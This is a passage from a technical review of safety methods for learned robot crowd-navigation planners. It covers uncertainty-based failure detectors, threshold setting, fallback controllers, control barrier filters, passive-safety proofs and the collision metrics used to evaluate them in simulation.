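Action noise is difficult for any such switch, because it presumably distorts ORCA's commands as much as the learned policy's. The perfect result with sensor noise also needs caution, because the noise had a standard deviation of up to 2, presumably in metres for positions, and the paper does not state whether ORCA received the noisy positions or the true ones. If it received the true ones, the switch replaced a faulty sensor with a perfect one, which no real robot can do. The simulated people also moved according to ORCA, so they followed the same avoidance rule as the fallback controller.

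The tests also don't show how much of the benefit comes from detecting unfamiliar situations. The ensemble's uncertainty barely changed when people moved faster, yet switching to ORCA still prevented 16 per cent of the collisions in those tests. Using ORCA near people may therefore help even when the ensemble detects nothing unusual. Flögel and colleagues could have measured this effect with a robot that switched to ORCA based only on its distance from people, but they did not test one.

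### Why the ensemble did worse

The ensemble had high epistemic uncertainty even in familiar scenes. Its heading threshold was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for dropout, so the networks' outputs had to differ more before the robot switched. Two agents who swap places meet head-on, and the 20 separately trained networks may well have learned to pass on different sides, which could explain the higher uncertainty. The 20 dropout passes all come from one network that learned one way of passing, so their outputs differ less to begin with. Flögel and colleagues did not check which side each network passed on.

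Internal features are also hard to compare across separate networks because each network can arrange them differently. The seventeenth feature may respond to the distance of the goal in one network and to a person's speed in another. Differences between the networks' features then reflect these arrangements, even in a familiar situation. Dropout avoids this problem because all its passes share one arrangement. As sensor noise increased, feature uncertainty rose by 1.84 times its original value per unit of noise with dropout, but by only 0.11 times with the ensemble.

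The researchers could also adjust the dropout rate after training, and they found that a suitable rate during testing was crucial for separating the sources of uncertainty. An ensemble has no equivalent setting. The comparison is good evidence against this particular ensemble, but an ensemble of risk predictors would avoid both the opposite habits and the mismatched features.

### Setting the threshold

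Flögel and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand, after studying how uncertainty changed under the same kinds of disturbance they used in the tests. The prevented collisions therefore show what the switch can do when its designer knows what will go wrong, but not how it would handle an unexpected problem, which is the main reason for having a detector. The researchers list setting the thresholds by hand as a drawback.

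The paper calls the trigger a probability of collision, but its value can only be 0 or 1. If it were a probability, a collision would follow in about a fifth of the cases rated 0.2. The paper reports two attempts to produce a graded estimate. Tuning a smooth curve by hand did not yield suitable settings, and a separate network trained to predict collisions performed well only with action noise.

Designers can choose a threshold less arbitrarily by using recorded runs. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble on a robot arm that handles laboratory glassware. They record the networks' disagreement during successful runs and set the threshold at a chosen quantile, such as the value that 95 per cent of readings stay below. The arm switches to a backup controller only after several high readings within a short window, so a momentary spike does not trigger the switch.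 Designers still have to tune the window length and the number of high readings required.

The 2025 method of Römer and colleagues sets its thresholds with conformal prediction, which limits the chance of a false alarm during a successful run similar to the recorded ones. It does not limit the chance of missing a failure, because that would require recordings of failures. Thresholds may also not work for a different policy. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), changing how the policy represented its actions often left disagreement below the threshold, so the detector classified almost everything as familiar.

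### People who look familiar but behave differently

Even a well-chosen threshold cannot help if the networks' disagreement does not rise. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this with three networks that predicted how a block would move when a simulated robot pushed it. When the floor became slippery partway through a run, prediction error rose to 2.8 times its normal level, but disagreement fell by 23 per cent. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13 per cent. An alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of normal runs went off in only 2 per cent of the slippery ones.

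The networks were trained on a single type of floor, so training did not require them to learn from how the block responded to a push. Removing all signs of motion from the recent images changed their error by at most a few per cent. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that a more varied ensemble would not help, because every network would fail to use the same evidence. Their experiment covers one simulated task with briefly trained networks, but a fully trained network also did not use the block's motion.

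This would explain why Lütjens and colleagues saw no clear rise in uncertainty with uncooperative pedestrians. Someone five metres away who is walking towards the robot looks the same whether or not they intend to give way. If the training crowd always gave way, the networks were trained on this observation many times and all predict that the robot can continue. The observation becomes unfamiliar only when the person is closer than a cooperative pedestrian would come. By then, the person may be well within the 3 metres that a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs to stop.

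Hidden people present a similar problem. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) points out that if everything visible is easy to predict, networks predicting what a car will observe next may agree even when another vehicle is hidden.

In the block experiment, the gap between the predicted and the observed next moment did double on the slippery floor. For pedestrians, the equivalent is the forecast error used to size conformal regions. A robot can use both forecast errors to detect people who behave unexpectedly and disagreement among the networks to detect observations unlike those in training.

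### Results from 2025 and 2026

Sun, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation*, use an ensemble of three networks to rate the risk of nearby points the robot could drive to. The robot discards points on which the networks disagree too much or whose worst-case risk is too high, then heads for the safest one left. The networks learned from risk scores produced by hand-written rules. The table compares success rates for the ensemble and for a planner that uses those rules directly, with 100 runs per setting and crowds of 5 to 30 pedestrians simulated with the social force model.

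| Setting | Hand-written rules | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| People react to the robot | 93% | 98% |
| People react, with a fixed obstacle | 89% | 93% |
| People ignore the robot | 74% | 81% |
| People ignore it, with a fixed obstacle | 71% | 80% |

Over all 400 runs, the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. But Sun and colleagues did not test a single network or an ensemble without the disagreement check, so it is unclear what caused the improvement. The ensemble's success rate still fell by 13 to 17 points when people ignored the robot. The researchers also demonstrated the planner on a real robot in a room where seven people kept getting in its way, but they give no success rate for real-world runs.

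An ensemble can also forecast people's movements. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) uses disagreement between forecasts to decide how much room the robot must leave.

The most detailed recent test of disagreement as a failure detector involves large models that control robot arms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compares how two networks gradually turn the same random noise into an action. By this measure, two networks that have both learned to treat left and right as equally good should show little disagreement, even though separate samples from them could point in opposite directions. For all three models tested, the measure tracked success rates better than the plain distance between actions did. For one model, the plain distance was slightly misleading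 because it tended to be higher on tasks where the model did better.

The new measure detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 72 per cent, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it left unflagged. It left 81 per cent of successes unflagged, so it must have caught only about 63 per cent of failures. The measure was 8 points better than the best alternative, but a robot among pedestrians could not rely on a detector that misses more than a third of failures.

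### The computing cost

More networks give a steadier estimate of disagreement. If the outputs follow a bell curve, the standard error of the variance estimated from $K$ networks is about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ times the variance. That is 71 per cent of the variance with 5 networks, 47 per cent with 10 and 32 per cent with 20. In experiments on exploration, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no appreciable improvement beyond ten networks.

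The computing time on the robot depends mainly on the size of the network. In 2018, Lütjens and colleagues ran 100 passes in 32 milliseconds on a cloud computer with two virtual processors. At that rate, 20 passes would take about 6 milliseconds, which fits within the 17 milliseconds between commands in a planner that runs 60 times a second. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) combines 20 dropout passes from each of three networks, 60 in total, to estimate uncertainty about where a robot's feet will land.

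Large models are much slower. The 2026 study by Römer and colleagues measured the extra time per decision and the balanced accuracy in trials on a real robot arm:

| Method | Extra time | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks | 251 ms | 78% |
| Two networks | 89 ms | 73% |
| Two networks, fewest calculations | 32 ms | 70% |
| One network and a copy with random changes to its weights | 29 ms | 68% |

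A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 38 centimetres in 251 milliseconds. For a small crowd planner, training time is the bigger concern. The planner of Malmir and colleagues took nine hours to train. At that rate, an ensemble of 20 networks would take about a week, while Monte Carlo dropout would need only one training run.

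## Falling back to a cautious controller

Once a detector judges a situation risky, the robot can slow down, stop, hand control to another policy, or change the learned planner's command only as much as safety requires. Slowing down shortens the robot's stopping distance, but it isn't always safe. In Wang and colleagues' real-robot trials, the best planner's only failure came when the robot did not get out of an approaching person's path in time. The robot was limited to 0.5 metres per second, well below the speeds the planner typically chose in training.

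### When stopping is unsafe

Malmir and colleagues used a rule that stopped their robot two seconds before expected contact, but the rule made collisions more frequent. They also tried shorter thresholds with the same trained planner.

| Robot stops if contact is nearer than | Collisions, 5 people | Collisions, 10 people | Timeouts, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops | 4.5% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
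| 0.5 s | 3.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 s | 4.1% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 s | 5.2% | 25.2% | 4.1% |
| 2.0 s | 5.7% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

Stopping very late prevents a few collisions, but stopping earlier leaves the robot standing in people's way. Even a real person might walk into it, for example while carrying a large box. Stopping can also endanger others. *Multi-Policy Decision Making for Reliable Navigation in Dynamic Uncertain Environments* (Mehta, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that waits too long to turn and blocks a pedestrian crossing.

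### Simulating the alternatives

Multi-policy decision making lets the robot compare candidate policies before choosing one. Researchers first used it for lane changes, and Mehta adapted it to pedestrians. The robot has three kinds of policy: Go-Solo heads for the goal while avoiding everyone, Follow stays behind a chosen person, and Stop brakes to a halt. With ten people in view, the robot has twelve candidates because it could follow any of the ten.

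The robot makes a new choice every 300 milliseconds. It draws 50 guesses about where people are and where they want to go, then simulates the next five seconds for each candidate under each guess. The simulated people react to the robot and to one another. Each run receives the cost

$$C=-\alpha\cdot\text{progress}+\text{blame}.$$

Progress is the distance gained towards the goal, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Blame is the sum of a penalty that applies only while the robot is moving and grows as the nearest person gets closer. The candidate with the lowest average cost takes control.

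Suppose $\alpha=1$. Go-Solo gains 5 metres with a blame of 6, so its cost is 1. Follow gains 3 metres with a blame of 1, so its cost is −2. Stop has a cost of about 0, so the robot follows. If the person ahead turns away and following would gain less than a metre, Stop has the lowest cost.

The method's cost leaves out the danger of somebody walking into a stationary robot, because blame applies only when the robot is moving. Its 50 guesses can also miss rare events. An outcome with a 2 per cent probability is absent from all 50 about 36 per cent of the time. Mehta found that random guesses often missed even likely, costly outcomes and made policies look better than they were, so a later version searches for dangerous outcomes directly. The simulated people follow the social force model, so the choice also depends on how accurate that model is.

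### Switching when people or scenes are unexpected

In *Intent-Aware Pedestrian Prediction for Adaptive Crowd Navigation* (Katyal, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the robot predicts where people will walk. It follows an aggressive policy while its predictions hold and switches to a risk-averse policy when they fail. The table shows collision rates over 500 trials per setting, with pedestrians who moved differently from those in training.

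| Pedestrians | SARL | With switching |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| 15 | 41.0% | 26.4% |
| 20 | 64.8% | 47.4% |

Trips took 46 to 64 per cent longer with switching, but timeouts stayed below 3 per cent. When a cruder predictor triggered the switch, the collision rate among five people fell only from 14.0 to 13.6 per cent. Katyal and colleagues give no results for the risk-averse policy on its own, so the robot might have done as well by being cautious all the time.

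Later systems switch when the input is unusual. Shen and colleagues' survey describes a 2023 method from Wu's group that makes an emergency stop if it estimates that the robot is about to enter a situation outside its training data. The system from Matsumoto's group scores how probable the current arrangement of people would be in the training crowd and switches to ORCA when the score is low. Flögel's robot also switches to ORCA, but does so when its network is uncertain. Each of these triggers may miss a person who is in a familiar place but has unfamiliar intentions.

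The fallback can also be a more capable model. *Think When It Matters* (Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) hands control to a vision-language model, which interprets images of the scene but is slower than the learned planner. The switch depends on how many recent time steps the robot spent within a metre of someone. That metre is measured between centres, which for this robot leaves 45 centimetres between bodies. If at least 70 per cent of the last ten steps must be clear, for example, the fourth close step triggers the switch. The combination raised success by 20 and 3 per cent on two simulated benchmarks and reduced collisions. However, because the trigger requires several close steps, it suits awkward encounters better than emergencies.

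### Thresholds and handing back control

Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026), in *DUGM-R*, chose their threshold from recorded runs. They froze a trained planner, ran it for 50,000 episodes, and trained a separate network to score the risk of a collision within four seconds if the planner stayed in control. On held-out validation runs, a threshold had to flag at least 90 per cent of dangerous moments and at most 25 per cent of safe ones, and give at least half a second of warning on average. Among the thresholds that qualified, they preferred those with fewer false alarms.

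The chosen value, 0.634, flagged 90.0 per cent of dangerous moments and 1.1 per cent of safe ones. At ten decisions a second, that is about seven false readings per minute of safe driving. The half-second minimum suits the study's small robot, which moves at up to 0.22 metres per second, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second takes 1.3 seconds to react and stop.

A single threshold can make the robot switch repeatedly between policies. The fallback slows the robot, the risk score drops, the learned planner resumes and speeds up, and the score rises again. Shen and colleagues warn that frequent switching can make the robot's movement oscillate. Feng and colleagues use two thresholds to prevent this. The fallback takes over when the risk score reaches 0.634 and keeps control until the score drops to 0.317. Another remedy, from *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*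 (2023), is to return control only after the risk has been acceptable for a set number of seconds, which also gives the learned controller a better starting point.

A fallback can reduce risk and still leave the robot stuck, for instance in a corner. Feng and colleagues train their fallback with a reward for lowering the risk score. They add 8 if the episode ends at the goal, −12 if it ends in a collision and −4 if it times out. The learned planner also has to work in the situation where the fallback hands control back. Six of the eight planners that Malmir and colleagues retrained stood still when no pedestrian was present. If a fallback waited for everyone to leave before handing control to one of these six, the robot would stay where it was.

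### How a safety filter changes a command

A safety filter leaves the learned planner in charge and checks each command before the motors receive it. A common design uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a robot at $\mathbf p_r$ and a person at $\mathbf p_i$, it can be the distance between them minus a required distance $D$:

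$$h_i=\|\mathbf p_r-\mathbf p_i\|-D.$$

If the robot moves with velocity $\mathbf u$ and the person with velocity $\mathbf v_i$, then $h_i$ changes at the rate $\mathbf n_i\cdot(\mathbf u-\mathbf v_i)$, where $\mathbf n_i$ is a vector of length one that points from the person to the robot. The filter requires

$$\mathbf n_i\cdot(\mathbf u-\mathbf v_i)\ge-\alpha h_i.$$

In words, the closing speed may be at most $\alpha$ times the distance left. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the two may approach at 1 metre per second when 1 metre is left, and at 0.1 when 10 centimetres are left. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

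$$\mathbf u^*=\underset{\mathbf u\in U}{\arg\min}\ \|\mathbf u-\mathbf u_{\text{planner}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to the condition for every person } i,$$

where $U$ contains the velocities the robot can reach. A safe command passes unchanged. An unsafe one becomes the nearest command that meets every condition. *CN-CBF* (2026) describes a filter of this family that runs 250 times a second.

For example, suppose the planner commands 1.5 metres per second straight ahead while a person stands 30 degrees to the left, with 0.8 metres left before the limit. The robot would approach the person at 1.3 metres per second, but only 0.8 metres per second is allowed. The nearest permitted command removes the excess 0.5 metres per second along the line to the person, so the robot slows to about 1.1 metres per second and veers 13 degrees to the right.

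If the person stands directly in front of the robot, the correction has no sideways part, so the robot slows down as it approaches and never gets past. A filter keeps the robot out of danger, but the planner still has to find a way around the person.

Distance alone doesn't show whether a moving robot can avoid a collision. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the example of a car that is still several metres from a wall but moving too fast to avoid it. Reachability analysis therefore looks for the states from which at least one sequence of commands avoids a collision. Calculating these states exactly is practical only for systems with few variables. The dissertation's CN-CBF filter uses a neural network to approximate this safe set for the robot and one pedestrian, then combines the results for all nearby pedestrians.

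### What the guarantee assumes

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, restates the theorem behind these filters. If some command within the robot's limits satisfies the condition wherever $h\ge0$, and the filter's output does not jump as the situation changes, then a robot that starts with $h\ge0$ will always have $h\ge0$. Kim objects that many robotics papers assume such a command always exists without checking.

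The check often fails with pedestrians. At $h=0$ the closing speed must be zero or less, so if a person walks straight towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, the robot has to retreat at least that fast. Malmir and colleagues' robot has a top speed of 1 metre per second and cannot reverse, so no filter can guarantee that nobody will ever touch it.

Braking limits matter even when nothing else moves. Kim simulated a robot with limited acceleration among ten fixed obstacles. With a simple rule that only kept the predicted next position clear, the robot collided in 87 to 93 per cent of trials. With a barrier filter designed for this kind of robot, it had no collisions when the filter's version of $\alpha$ was 2 or less. At 5, the robot collided in up to 82 per cent of trials because the filter let it approach obstacles too fast to brake in time.

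The theorem also assumes correct positions and continuous control, but a real filter holds each command until its next calculation. At a closing speed of 2.9 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 1.2 centimetres between calculations if the filter runs 250 times a second, and by 14.5 centimetres if it runs 20 times a second. *Can I join you?* (2026) therefore describes its filter, which runs at fixed intervals, as a safety intervention and not a guarantee of collision-free behaviour.

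### Standing still at the moment of contact

A weaker promise is within reach of ordinary wheeled robots: if contact happens, the robot will already be stationary. This property is called passive safety. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved it with a theorem prover for robots that steer along curves. The robot may continue only if its distance from every person exceeds

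$$\frac{v_r^2}{2b}+V\frac{v_r}{b}+\left(\frac Ab+1\right)\left(\frac A2\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon(v_r+V)\right).$$

Here $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $b$ its braking rate, $A$ its maximum acceleration, $\varepsilon$ the longest time between decisions and $V$ the highest speed a person can reach. If the condition does not hold, the robot has to brake. With $A=0$ the formula reduces to the stopping distance derived for the safety requirement. If the robot may still be accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared during the delay, the required distance at a speed of 1 metre per second rises from 2.0 to 2.3 metres.

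The proof assumes that nobody exceeds $V$, but it assumes nothing about where people want to go. The basic version also requires the robot to see in every direction. A variant for robots with a limited field of view makes them responsible only for what they can see, and requires them to be able to stop within that area. *SafeGuardPF* (2016) used a similar speed limit on a real robot that crossed paths with a person.

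Passive safety limits the force of a collision more than the number of collisions. If someone walks into a stationary robot at 1.4 metres per second, the impact speed is less than half what it would be if the robot were also driving at them at 1.5. But the rule allows the robot to stop right in front of a person who no longer has room to avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved a stronger version that adds the distance the person needs:

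$$\tau V+\frac{V^2}{2b_o},$$

where $\tau$ is the person's reaction time and $b_o$ their braking rate. With half a second and 1 metre per second squared, this adds 1.7 metres, so a robot at 1.5 metres per second needs 4.7 metres instead of 3.0.

### What worst-case caution costs in a crowd

Such distances are hard to keep even in a fairly open hall. At a density of 0.2 people per square metre (five square metres per person on average), the expected number of people within a radius $r$ of the robot is $0.2\,\pi r^2$, with $r$ in metres. If people are scattered at random, the probability that nobody is within that radius is $e^{-0.2\,\pi r^2}$.

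| Robot's speed | Distance that must be clear | People expected inside | Chance that nobody is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 3.0 m | 5.7 | 0.4% |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.1 m | 0.8 | 47% |

A robot that applies the worst case in every direction can almost never drive at 1.5 metres per second in this hall. It slows down until the circle is small enough, but even at 0.5 metres per second somebody is inside it about half the time, so the robot crawls and often stops. The table also leaves out the width of bodies. Adding 65 centimetres for the radii of the robot and a person raises the expected number of people in the circle to about 8 at 1.5 metres per second and about 2 at 0.5 metres per second. The test crowds of Zhang and colleagues were 6 to 12 times as dense as the crowd in this hall.

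A more sophisticated controller can't avoid this loss of speed without assuming more about people. *Time-Optimal Path Tracking with ISO Safety Guarantees* (2023) proves for its own setting that if a robot moves any faster than the worst-case rule allows, a person could move in a way that causes a collision before the robot stops. Designers who want more speed have to rule out some of those movements, for example by assuming that a person walking away won't turn and run back.

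Planning further ahead makes the problem worse unless the planner accounts for its own future corrections. Model-predictive control computes a path several seconds long, carries out only the first command, and then plans again with new observations. Andersson, Wzorek and colleagues used a four-second path for a small flying robot in *Model-Predictive Control with Stochastic Collision Avoidance using Bayesian Policy Optimization* (2016). They calculated that if the robot had to allow for everything a pedestrian might do in that time, each path would have to end 6 or 11 metres from the person, depending on how they modelled the uncertainty. Because the robot replans ten times a second and can respond when the person turns, they capped how much the margin kept from the pedestrian could grow along the path, and tuned the cap in simulation until collisions were rare enough. This gives the robot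 more room to move, but makes its safety depend on the simulated people used for tuning.

*Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) also plans with predictions but keeps a full stop available in case people do not behave as predicted. Even a correct filter can leave the robot with nowhere to go. In an experiment in *Safe-SAGE* (2026), a person forced the robot back towards the wall of a U-shaped corridor and then stood still, and the robot stayed trapped.

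### Learned planners with filters

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, point out that learned planners have no formal proof of stability without an addition such as a barrier function or reachability analysis. To measure what a barrier filter adds in practice, Kim trained two planners with PPO, one with a standard reward and one with an extra penalty for breaking the barrier condition, and tested both among 20 moving obstacles over 500 episodes.

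| Reward in training | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| With barrier penalty | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter nearly halved collisions for the standard planner. In every version, successes and collisions add up to 100 per cent, so the filter did not cause timeouts. The simulated robot could change velocity instantly, yet about one episode in ten still ended in a collision. Kim attributes these collisions to two limitations: the conditions for several obstacles can conflict, and the filter acts only every tenth of a second. With the filter on, the extra penalty made a difference of only five episodes, which could be chance.

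Designers also have to decide whether to use the filter during training. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained with a filter but no matching reward did well with the filter and markedly worse without it. A policy trained with both could reach its goal without the filter. *DiffCVaR* (2026) argues for training the planner and the safety layer together, because a filter added afterwards can make the robot too conservative. Timeout rates may miss some of this excess caution, so it is useful to count shorter freezes separately, as *HiCrowd* (2026) does.

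Most filters need people's positions as input. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a network to act as the filter using onboard observations from an ordinary camera. When the planner would drive the robot towards a crossing person, the filter slows, steers or stops it. The theorem does not cover the network's errors, so trust in such a filter has to come from tests, as it does for the planner.

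### Predictive control as a partner or a replacement

A robot with a learned planner, a detector, a filter and a fallback already has most of the parts a predictive controller needs. Some designers therefore have a predictive controller issue the final command instead of the learned network. The survey by Shen and colleagues describes predictive controllers that use learned forecasts of people's paths, including one that keeps the robot out of conformal regions around those forecasts. Another optimises the robot's path and people's responses together, but it models those responses with ORCA and so relies on cooperation. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023) uses several predictive controllers and runs the least cautious one until the estimated risk passes a threshold.

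The case for replacing a learned planner with a predictive controller is that the controller treats distance and speed limits as explicit constraints. An operator who wants a slower robot in a hospital can lower the speed limit, whereas a learned planner may need retraining or may behave badly at the new speed, as Wang's did. Engineers can also inspect the planned path and see which constraint made the robot stop.

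Recent results show that taking the learned network out of direct control need not reduce performance. In simulation, *Hierarchical Learning-Enhanced MPC for Safe Crowd Navigation with Heterogeneous Constraints* (2025) reports 99.4 per cent success and 0.5 per cent collisions. Its controller performed as well as the same group's earlier end-to-end learned planner, or slightly better. But learning still guides this controller, so the result is stronger evidence for moving the network out of direct control than for removing it.

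In Wang's trials, the standard predictive controller succeeded in far fewer runs than either learned planner, but it treated people as occupied patches of floor and ignored their velocity, which the learned planners received. A fair test would give both the same information. Predictive control also depends on forecasts that can be wrong, and with wide margins it freezes like any other cautious planner. It is still a sensible first choice for a slow delivery robot that tracks people reliably, and a learned planner should replace it only after outperforming a version that uses people's velocities.

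## Measuring collision risk in simulation

A robot's planner, detector, filter and fallback controller affect one another, so an evaluator has to test them together. Most of this testing has to happen in simulation, because it takes thousands of episodes and in some the robot will hit someone. The evaluator starts from the place where the robot will work and tries to estimate how often the robot will hit people there.

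### Choosing the conditions and the crowds

A safety claim applies only to the operating conditions tested, which include the width of the passages, the number of people per square metre, the speeds of the people and the robot, and how well the sensors work. For a hospital robot, the evaluator would count people in the busiest corridor at visiting time and test at that density or higher.

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) adds two conditions. The first is whether the people are used to robots, because people change how they behave after the first few encounters. The second is how well the test covers unusual cases, such as erratic, uncooperative people. Existing benchmarks cover such cases poorly, according to *SocRATES* (2024).

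The test crowds should follow policies that were not used to train the planner or set its thresholds. For example, Ng and colleagues tested on six unseen crowds, and Sigal and colleagues tested on denser mixed crowds. The evaluator should also keep some crowds secret from the developer, because a developer who retrains the planner after every failed test gradually turns the test crowd into a training crowd.

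At least one simulated crowd should contain people who stop without warning. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) studied how navigation models respond when a pedestrian pauses. Human operators waited correctly in 81.8 per cent of pauses, whereas the models typically abandoned the person they were meant to follow or drove on into that person's space.

### Changing one condition at a time

If a crowd becomes denser, faster and less cooperative at once, an evaluator cannot tell which change caused a rise in collisions. The evaluator should therefore start from one baseline and vary density, walking speed, reactivity and sensor error one at a time, with the same starting positions each time.

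Simulations should measure collision risk at several obstacle densities, because safety filters that perform equally well at one density can differ at another, and their ranking can reverse. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) changed only the number of obstacles around a humanoid robot. With 5 obstacles, none of three safety filters allowed a collision. With 15, a control barrier filter allowed 35 collisions and another filter allowed 168. With 30, the same two filters allowed 106 and 96.

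Whether simulated pedestrians react to the robot can matter even more. When pedestrians ignored the robot, Santjoko and colleagues recorded collisions in 20.8 per cent of episodes for the learned planner CrowdNav++, 29.2 per cent for ORCA and 76.0 per cent for BRNE, a planner that models how people and the robot adjust to each other. They attribute the poor results of ORCA and BRNE to the assumption, built into both planners, that pedestrians will also act to avoid collisions.

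Sensor error can make a robot look safer than it is. In *Following the Human Thread in Social Navigation* (2024), a simulated robot had to find a person and follow them. When its sensors updated more slowly, it had a lower collision rate because it spent less time following the person. An evaluator who changes the sensors should check that the robot still meets people as often as before.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built *PopNavShift*, a test that uses matched episodes. They gave a language model 600 invented personal profiles and asked how each person would react to a robot in eight situations. A fixed formula converted the answers into walking speed, preferred clearance, reaction delay and other settings. The researchers then ran the same 312 episodes with every combination of eight populations and three robot controllers, for a total of 7,488 runs. They also ran each episode without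 a robot to measure how much the robot delays each pedestrian.

| Robot's controller | Hit a person | Hit something else | Timed out | Average delay per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids people at the last moment | 2.6% | 0.1% | 7.0% | 1.25 s |
| Pulls aside early and waits | 5.4% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 1.06 s |
| ORCA | 2.1% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 0.65 s |

ORCA hit the fewest people, but a single collision rate would rank it last. The controller designed to be the most considerate hit people most often and timed out most often.

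In one test, Tan and colleagues changed only how hurried 202 of the pedestrian profiles were. This changed which of two controllers performed better in 8.6 per cent of comparisons of the robot's travel time and 22.4 per cent of comparisons of average pedestrian delay. A planner that performs best among relaxed pedestrians may therefore not be best among hurried ones. The researchers did not calibrate these synthetic populations against real people, so the percentages do not describe any actual city.

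### Recording who moved into whom

For each contact, the evaluator should store the velocities of the robot, $\mathbf v_r$, and the person, $\mathbf v_h$, just before impact. With $\mathbf n$ for a vector of length one pointing from the robot to the person, the closing speed is

$$c=\underbrace{\mathbf n\cdot\mathbf v_r}_{\text{robot's part}}+\underbrace{(-\mathbf n\cdot\mathbf v_h)}_{\text{person's part}}.$$

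If the robot drives at 0.5 m/s towards someone approaching at 1.4 m/s, the closing speed is 1.9 m/s, and the robot contributes 0.5 m/s of it. If the robot drives at 1.0 m/s into the back of someone walking away at 0.4 m/s, the closing speed is only 0.6 m/s, but the robot caused all of it. The evaluator can compare closing speeds with crash-test results, such as the maximum of 1.5 m/s that Paez-Granados and Billard recommend.

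The robot's speed at contact is a poor measure of blame on its own, because a robot that cuts in front of a pedestrian and stops has a speed of zero when the pedestrian walks into it. Storing the last two or three seconds before contact reveals such cases, and also shows whether the pedestrian could see the robot and whether the fallback controller was active.

The evaluator should take these data from the simulator's geometry, since a planner's confidence is a poor guide to collision risk. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested how well various signals predict collisions by robots that follow spoken or written directions, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For moves from places where the robot had not yet got stuck, signals from the navigation policies scored 0.478 to 0.645, while depth readings scored 0.714 to 0.851.

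### The usual measures and how they mislead

Suppose $N$ episodes include $N_g$ that end at the goal, $N_c$ that end in a collision and $N_t$ that run out of time. The success, collision and timeout rates are

$$S=\frac{N_g}{N},\qquad C=\frac{N_c}{N},\qquad T=\frac{N_t}{N},\qquad S+C+T=1.$$

The last equation holds only if contact ends the episode. Otherwise the robot can hit someone, drive on and still count as successful. The planner of Zhang and colleagues did this in about one episode in eight in its densest crowd. Papers also measure collisions differently. *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports the share of episodes with a collision and lists people and obstacles separately. Francis and colleagues define the collision measure as the number of contacts along a path.

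Three other measures describe how close the robot came to a collision. If $d(t)$ is the gap between the robot's body and the nearest person's at time $t$, the minimum distance and the time spent in personal space are

$$d_{\min}=\min_t d(t),\qquad T_D=\Delta t\times\text{number of time steps with } d(t)<D.$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step and $D$ the radius of personal space. Time to collision, which assumes that both keep going straight, is the smallest $\tau\ge0$ that satisfies

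$$\|(\mathbf p_h-\mathbf p_r)+\tau(\mathbf v_h-\mathbf v_r)\|=r_r+r_h,$$

where $\mathbf p$ stands for positions and $r$ for body radii. With a gap of 3 metres and a head-on closing speed of 2.5 metres per second, $\tau$ is 1.2 seconds.

A robot that parks in an empty corner scores perfectly on nearly all of these measures, because it hits nobody, keeps a large minimum distance and spends no time in personal space. Only its success and timeout rates show that it never reaches its goal, so evaluators should always report timeouts next to collisions. Francis and colleagues also recommend two measures of shorter freezes: the time a robot spends stalled and the number of periods in which it gets no closer to its goal.

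A high average minimum distance can hide frequent collisions. In *RANGER* (2026), one stripped-down version of a planner hit pedestrians in 27.7 per cent of episodes, yet its minimum distance averaged 1.36 metres because many wide passes outweighed the collisions. The share of episodes with a minimum distance below 0.2 metres, or the average over the worst episodes (CVaR), would have revealed the collisions.

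Time to collision does not capture the risk from people who walk close beside the robot. Someone 10 centimetres away with the same velocity has an infinite time to collision, although a single sideways step would bring them into contact.

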